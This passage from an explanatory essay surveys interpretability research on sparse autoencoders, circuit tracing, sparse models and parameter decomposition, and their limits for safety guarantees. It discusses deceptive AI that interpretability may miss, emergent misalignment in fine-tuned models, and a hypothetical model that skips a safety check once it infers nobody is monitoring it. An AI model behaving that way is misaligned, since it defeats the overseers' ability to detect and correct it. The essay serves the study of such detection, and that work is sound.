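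Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote the post, agreed with most of what Marks wrote. He had himself become less optimistic about interpretability and moved towards other work on model internals and evaluations, though he also thought SAEs were underperforming for the effort the field had put into them.

One of Nanda's colleagues then compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group data without predefined categories. These are useful for a first look at unfamiliar data, but they can leave things out or draw boundaries in odd places. Once researchers have a hypothesis, a method trained on labelled examples will probably work better. On this view, an SAE's dictionary is one reasonable way to group activations, with no reason to expect the groups to match the model's own units.

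Marks agreed, and said he had been treating SAEs as "fancy clustering" all along. He had not fully appreciated how many people were excited about SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, which he took to require an exhaustive and highly accurate account of the model's computation. He conceded that these people "probably do have a big update to make". The concession matters because Marks was defending SAEs in this exchange.

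He had never shared that hope. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. He attributed only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has anticipated, and suspected that Nanda and his colleagues attributed nearly all of it to them. Even that 35 percent doesn't all depend on a complete list, since an incomplete one can reveal surprises too.

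Marks saw more value in overseeing a model's thinking when no available data isolates the part of it that matters. Suppose a model gives correct answers during training. Its answers may reflect what it believes or what it expects the human to believe. If the human was right about every training question, both mechanisms gave identical answers, and no classifier trained on that data can separate them. Someone who understood the model's internals, even roughly, might be able to tell them apart. Another commenter doubted that this would come up much in practice, because developers willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put the same work into collecting better data.

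### Which results count against what

Marks's distinction between SAEs and interpretability is useful, but enumerative safety needs to be assessed separately from both. The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each kind of result counts against the goal of a complete list, SAEs as a method, and interpretability in general.

| Result | Complete list | SAEs | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
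| Dictionaries lack latents for concepts the model knows | Strongly | Strongly | Weakly |
| New seeds and dictionary sizes give different lists | Strongly | Strongly | Weakly |
| Part of the reconstruction error stays the same as dictionaries grow | Moderately | Strongly | Weakly |
| Latents absorb cases that belong to other latents | Weakly | Moderately | Not at all |
| Linear probes detect harmful requests better than latents do | Weakly | Moderately | Moderately |
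| Counting or deleting words works about as well as using latents | Not at all | Weakly | Moderately |

The results that count most against a complete list therefore had little to do with Google DeepMind's experiment. Researchers had found them by examining the dictionaries, and they would hold even if SAE probes had done best in every comparison. Absorption counts less against the goal than against ordinary SAEs, because Matryoshka SAEs had already reduced it. Smith and colleagues cited that as a reason for optimism, but said it was extremely hard to tell which faults were fundamental and which were fixable.

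Enough computing power might, in principle, fix the problem of missing latents. The disagreement between runs is harder to dismiss, because in Paulo and Belrose's experiments larger dictionaries agreed less across runs. Still, neither result proves that a complete list is impossible. Another method might find a stable set of features that SAEs cannot, and a safety claim about regions of activation space might not need a unique list.

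Google DeepMind's decision to step back is only weak evidence about whether the goal can be reached. A team has to consider how much it can achieve for its effort, and it could reasonably abandon a goal that is possible but distant. But the decision did leave fewer people improving SAEs, the method that had made a complete list look reachable. The team had made scaling SAEs one of its two main goals a year earlier.

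### Urgency, and doubts about reliability

Over the next two months, leading figures at both companies published essays about interpretability. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the field had become urgent. Developers find it very difficult to stop a model from knowing or revealing dangerous information, and they can discover a jailbreak only by coming across one that works. If they could look inside the model, he wrote, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and identify its dangerous knowledge. He also thought opacity was keeping AI out of safety-critical and high-stakes financial work, because nobody can fully set limits on how a model behaves.

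A claim to block every jailbreak would be universal, like the claims Anthropic's researchers wanted to make in 2022. Amodei set a more modest target for 2027, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models. A tool could meet that target and still miss the one rare feature that makes a universal claim false.

In May, Nanda (2025) published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay written in a personal capacity. He did not expect current lines of research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems. He still wanted people to invest in interpretability as one layer among several. Other layers might include honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions, and fine-tuning a model to be more forthcoming. He also complained that people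 dismiss methods based only on a model's behaviour as unreliable, when interpretability is not highly reliable either.

Layers can be useful even if each of them is mediocre. If three checks each miss 10 percent of deceptive models, and their failures are independent, all three miss only:

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

That is one deceptive model in a thousand. But the checks may well not fail independently, since a model that is good at hiding its intentions from one could be good at hiding them from the others. Even if they do fail independently, some chance of failure remains, which enumerative safety was meant to avoid.

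Nanda and Amodei disagreed less than this may suggest. Both wanted more work on interpretability, but Amodei was mostly describing what good tools would make possible, while Nanda was predicting how reliable the tools would be. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised Nanda's position as saying that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Nanda himself said in the interview that he no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model isn't being deceptive, but that he didn't think anything else could either. He was keen that people not give up on the field because of this.

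### The pragmatic turn

By early December 2025, the team was describing its new direction as a general approach. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that over the previous year the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team would choose problems that suited its skills and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are stand-ins for the real aim that researchers can attempt with today's models. It urged other researchers with similar goals to do the same.

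Google DeepMind also recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

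Judging work by proxy tasks leaves little room for enumerative safety, even without any doubts about SAEs. A team that works this way needs a score, and nobody knows how to score the completeness of a feature list for a real language model. Researchers could spend years getting closer to a complete list without beating a simple probe on any task that the probe already does well.

Some people thought the field was giving up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* says the pragmatic approach is appealing when safety problems are pressing, but calls it "quietly broken". It describes the older approach as a slow bet that really understanding neural networks will pay off in ways nobody can specify in advance. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained of a "very marginalist mindset" among AI safety researchers and said large parts of the field were no longer even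 trying to solve the whole problem. The commenter added that pragmatic interpretability was not the main target of this complaint.

The critics are right that proxy tasks favour dangers people already know how to describe. But in the ambitious approach, falling reconstruction errors and well-labelled latents had looked like progress towards a complete list, even though they guaranteed very little. A new ambitious programme would need a better way to tell if it was failing.

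### Laboratories that carried on

Google DeepMind's decision covered only its own team, and even that team kept working on SAEs. In December 2025 the company released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 open models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. This fits what the team had said in March about keeping SAEs as a tool. Outside researchers can use the collection to investigate a particular behaviour without assuming that it lists all of a model's features.

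Anthropic kept working on methods related to SAEs as well. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, researchers were already discussing new results with cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic uses to trace circuits across a model. Nanda's colleague, who had compared SAEs to clustering, liked this work because it allowed for the need to sometimes correct the units by hand. Conmy found it exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before it would be directly useful for safety.

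Goodfire was still publishing research on SAEs in 2026, including its method for recovering curved shapes from groups of latents. Academic researchers also defended SAEs, on narrower grounds than before. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They believe this explains why some studies found SAEs disappointing and others found them useful. However, a dictionary can reveal surprising concepts while missing most of the model's features.

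## What are incomplete lists used for, and who still seeks a complete account?

An incomplete list can still include a feature that nobody had thought of, which is why Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones. In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of a large set of news headlines, kept the latents that best predicted how much attention each headline received, and had a language model label them. More of the hypotheses produced this way were statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and people rated them as more helpful. The same approach, applied to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, showed that raters often preferred toxic responses.

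An unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work. Once researchers have a hypothesis, they can label the data for the concept themselves and stop using the latent. A latent that misses half the cases of a concept would be a bad detector, but it can still suggest the right hypothesis. This is a good argument, but it only addresses false leads. If the SAE has no latent for a concept, later checks will not reveal the omission.

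The earlier results also fit this distinction less neatly than Peng and colleagues' main claim suggests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs are increasingly competitive at acting on known concepts. Simpler methods can also make discoveries, as they did with Kantamneni and colleagues' punctuation cue and in Anthropic's auditing game.

### Ten latents out of 2.1 million

OpenAI used an SAE to investigate a real safety problem called emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) examines what changed inside GPT-4o when this happened.

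They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and compared the average activity of the 2.1 million latents in an SAE for its middle layer. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most, then steered the original model with each one and narrowed the set to ten that made it misbehave. Steering in the opposite direction made the misaligned models behave better, which is stronger evidence than the rise in activity alone.

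The most influential of the ten, which the OpenAI team called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Its change in activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It also gave early warning of misalignment, since its activity rose substantially when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. In the mixtures the team tried, misalignment appeared only once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad.

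This is one of the best results for SAEs in safety research. Using a dictionary that nobody claimed was complete, the team found a plausible explanation: the model had learned various characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the nasty ones. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler ways of studying activations, though they don't report a controlled comparison.

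The labels of the other nine latents would be less helpful to someone inspecting a list. Several concern sarcasm, and others are "understatement", "scathing review" and "first person narrative". Someone reading through 2.1 million labels would have no obvious reason to stop at the last of these. OpenAI's researchers found these latents because they already had a misbehaving model and could test which latents affected the misbehaviour. The fine-tuned models also differed in how they misbehaved, and no single latent reproduced any model's full pattern.

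To rely less on knowing the problem in advance, the team ranked the latents using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read. But the steering step still needed a test for misbehaviour, and the researchers don't know how well their method would work without one. They describe their case as relatively easy because the misbehaviour was common, easy to recognise and caused by a brief fine-tuning run.

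In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Some concerned deception and manipulation, which someone inspecting the latents would notice. Steering with a single latent made well-behaved models give misaligned responses up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The explanation therefore seems to apply beyond GPT-4o.

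### A catalogue of known dangers

Some researchers have tried to list only a model's safety-related features. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. To find candidates, they wrote pairs of queries that differed only in whether a concept was present, and looked for latents that responded mainly when it was.

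The number of features they found depended heavily on how many latents they allowed to be active at once. The table shows five SAEs for the same part of the same layer, each with 20,480 latents.

| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

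The model was the same each time, so the count can't measure how many safety-related features it has. The SAE that reconstructed the activations most accurately produced no usable safety latents. Weng and colleagues sensibly preferred the setting that produced the most latents of this kind, since they wanted a detailed catalogue to search. They had chosen the four subjects beforehand, so the catalogue would be little help with dangers outside them.

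Finding one unexpected problem doesn't show how many others remain. Two independent searches would provide some evidence, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one audit finds 10 problems and another finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. If all problems are equally easy to find, the second audit found 4 of the first audit's 10, or 40 percent, so its 8 problems should be about 40 percent of the total:

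$$N \approx \frac{10 \times 8}{4} = 20$$

Together, the two audits found 14 different problems, which leaves about 6 undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both audits tend to find the same easy problems, and it leaves out problems that neither method can detect. A single audit wouldn't allow even this rough estimate.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced a way to follow a model's computation from a prompt to its answer. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Each of the transcoder's latents reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph then shows which latents are active on a given prompt and how much each contributes to the others and to the answer.

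The technique has produced some surprising explanations. Peng and colleagues describe a model completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active as soon as the first line ended, which suggests the model had planned its rhyme before starting the second line. Experiments that changed the model's activations supported this. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

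A transcoder makes errors just as an SAE does. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains how the graphs deal with them. For each layer, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed:

$$y = \hat{y} + e$$

Here $y$ is the layer's real output on the prompt, $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's version and $e$ is the difference. The graph therefore always reproduces the model's actual answer, however bad the transcoder is. But the errors appear as unlabeled nodes, and nobody has broken them down further. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* points out that these nodes often carry a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially on complex, rare or out-of-distribution prompts, which matter most for a guarantee.

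Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. The original graphs also took the model's attention patterns (which earlier tokens it draws on) as given, so they couldn't show why the model drew on one token rather than another. The team later developed a way to explain some of this.

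A graph with small errors can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model reads a server log, infers that nobody is monitoring it, and therefore skips a safety check. A faithful graph would have one latent for the log and another for the absence of monitoring. But a cross-layer transcoder can let the first latent write the results of both steps directly, which reproduces the behaviour with one active latent instead of two. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut, and the inspector sees only a harmless-looking connection between the log and the skipped check.

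*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of rewriting in a small artificial model whose true computation is known. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but different kinds of transcoder sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

### Building a model that people can read

OpenAI tried to build models with less superposition in the first place, an idea Elhage and colleagues had considered in 2022. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept across many neurons.

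The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it when they replaced everything else with its average activity. At the same level of performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary one.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. When the researchers removed the circuits for their tasks from the model, its performance dropped severely.

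Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and closes the list with two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that this should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the model may treat a nested list as a flat one. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

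This is better evidence for the ambitious approach than even many convincing labels. The researchers predicted a failure on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit, as an inspector would need to do. But they had chosen three tasks for closer study because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main components of the quotation circuit also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them, so 32 remain to be explained.

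The biggest drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model that people can fully understand. Some neurons still had several roles, and the researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

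They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one with "bridges", which translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The researchers suggest training a sparse model to imitate a frontier model only on important subjects such as deception. This might help with a safety case, but the explanation would cover only the text chosen for it.

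*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. The share of all weights explained is much higher because a weight of zero needs no explanation, but that figure can be misleading. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, someone who had explained none of the nonzero weights could still claim to have explained 99.9 percent of all weights.

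### The case for continuing

In December 2025, two days after Google DeepMind published its case for pragmatic interpretability, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defended the attempt to understand neural networks fully. Gao, who had worked on both the GPT-4 SAE and the sparse models, was giving his personal view.

He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message reveals only a little, so the programmer can easily misunderstand what is happening. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, including mistakes the programmer hadn't suspected. He also expects future AI to be very different from today's models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Developers who don't know why a safety method works won't be able to tell when it is about to fail.

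Gao disagrees that ambitious research has no good way to measure progress. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and check whether the model still performs well. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and try to move towards stricter ones. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that ambitious researchers couldn't tell if they were failing. The zero scores also show how far the field was from a complete account at the end of 2025.

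A commenter on the essay objected that full human understanding is unattainable, because the world is very detailed and AI models absorb much of that detail. Answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure in it would change the answer. The commenter asked how ambitious researchers' work would differ from pragmatic interpretability if they settled for answers that are more reliable but not certain.

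This objection is serious for enumerative safety, which requires showing that nothing outside the list matters. Gao accepts that complete understanding may be impossible but argues that the potential benefit justifies trying. His nearer-term goal is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers could explain a model on every small region of its data without ever finding one explanation that holds across all regions. This could happen if the same part of the model plays different roles in different regions. Researchers who study the model's weights instead of its activations have dealt with this problem most directly.

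### Dividing up the weights

A model's weights stay the same on every input, so an account of all the weights would in principle cover inputs that nobody has sampled. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that splits a trained network into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, the method first flattens the network into one long list of weights. Each component is then as large as the whole network, so the method requires a lot of computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation by using much simpler components, but still tested the method only on small models.

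In 2026, a team led by Goodfire applied a new version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each of the model's weight matrices as:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^{\top}$ responds to one direction in the incoming activation, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is what the pieces leave out, and training is meant to make it small and unnecessary.

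This sum is complete, but so is a file of the model's weights, so completeness alone isn't much of an achievement. The pieces also have to correspond to something the model does. A decomposition could be trivial, with a separate piece for every training example, much as an SAE of unlimited size could memorise every activation.

To prevent this, the researchers train a second network to predict which pieces matter for each token. Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should then leave the answer unchanged. Suppose one piece pushes the model towards a lie with strength 3 and another pushes against it with strength 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under a weaker test. Removing only the second would make the model more likely to lie, so both count as important under the stricter rule, as an inspector would want.

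Nobody can test every combination, so the method searches for the most damaging one and trains against it. If the rule holds, explanations of separate examples should fit together. The model could keep the pieces needed for one sentence along with those needed for another, and still answer both correctly. Researchers could then build from single examples towards a complete account, which the mathematician doubted was possible.

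The decomposition covers 24 weight matrices but not the ones that convert tokens to and from activations. About 10,000 pieces are in use, and each token needs 205 of them on average. With all of them switched on and the remainder left out, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 82 percent of its training. With only the pieces marked as important, this falls to between 8 and 12 percent. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE gave a figure of 10 percent, though the two models may have improved by different amounts over the same share of their training.

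Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the search for damaging combinations for longer. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, where 0 means no change, and found a distance of 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore changes the model's output drastically.

The researchers don't think a good decomposition needs to survive every possible attack, because an attacker who searches hard enough can exploit tiny amounts of interference that have no effect in normal use. But they want more robustness than they have, and they don't know how much is enough for explanations to fit together. They have explained only a few of the model's behaviours so far, and they haven't fully worked out how the pieces interact inside neurons, where one piece's effect can depend on another's.

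As a practical standard in the meantime, they suggest that a decomposition should hold up under the changes researchers are likely to make and the inputs they care about. This would be enough for someone who wants to edit a model, but a guarantee would also have to cover inputs that nobody expects.
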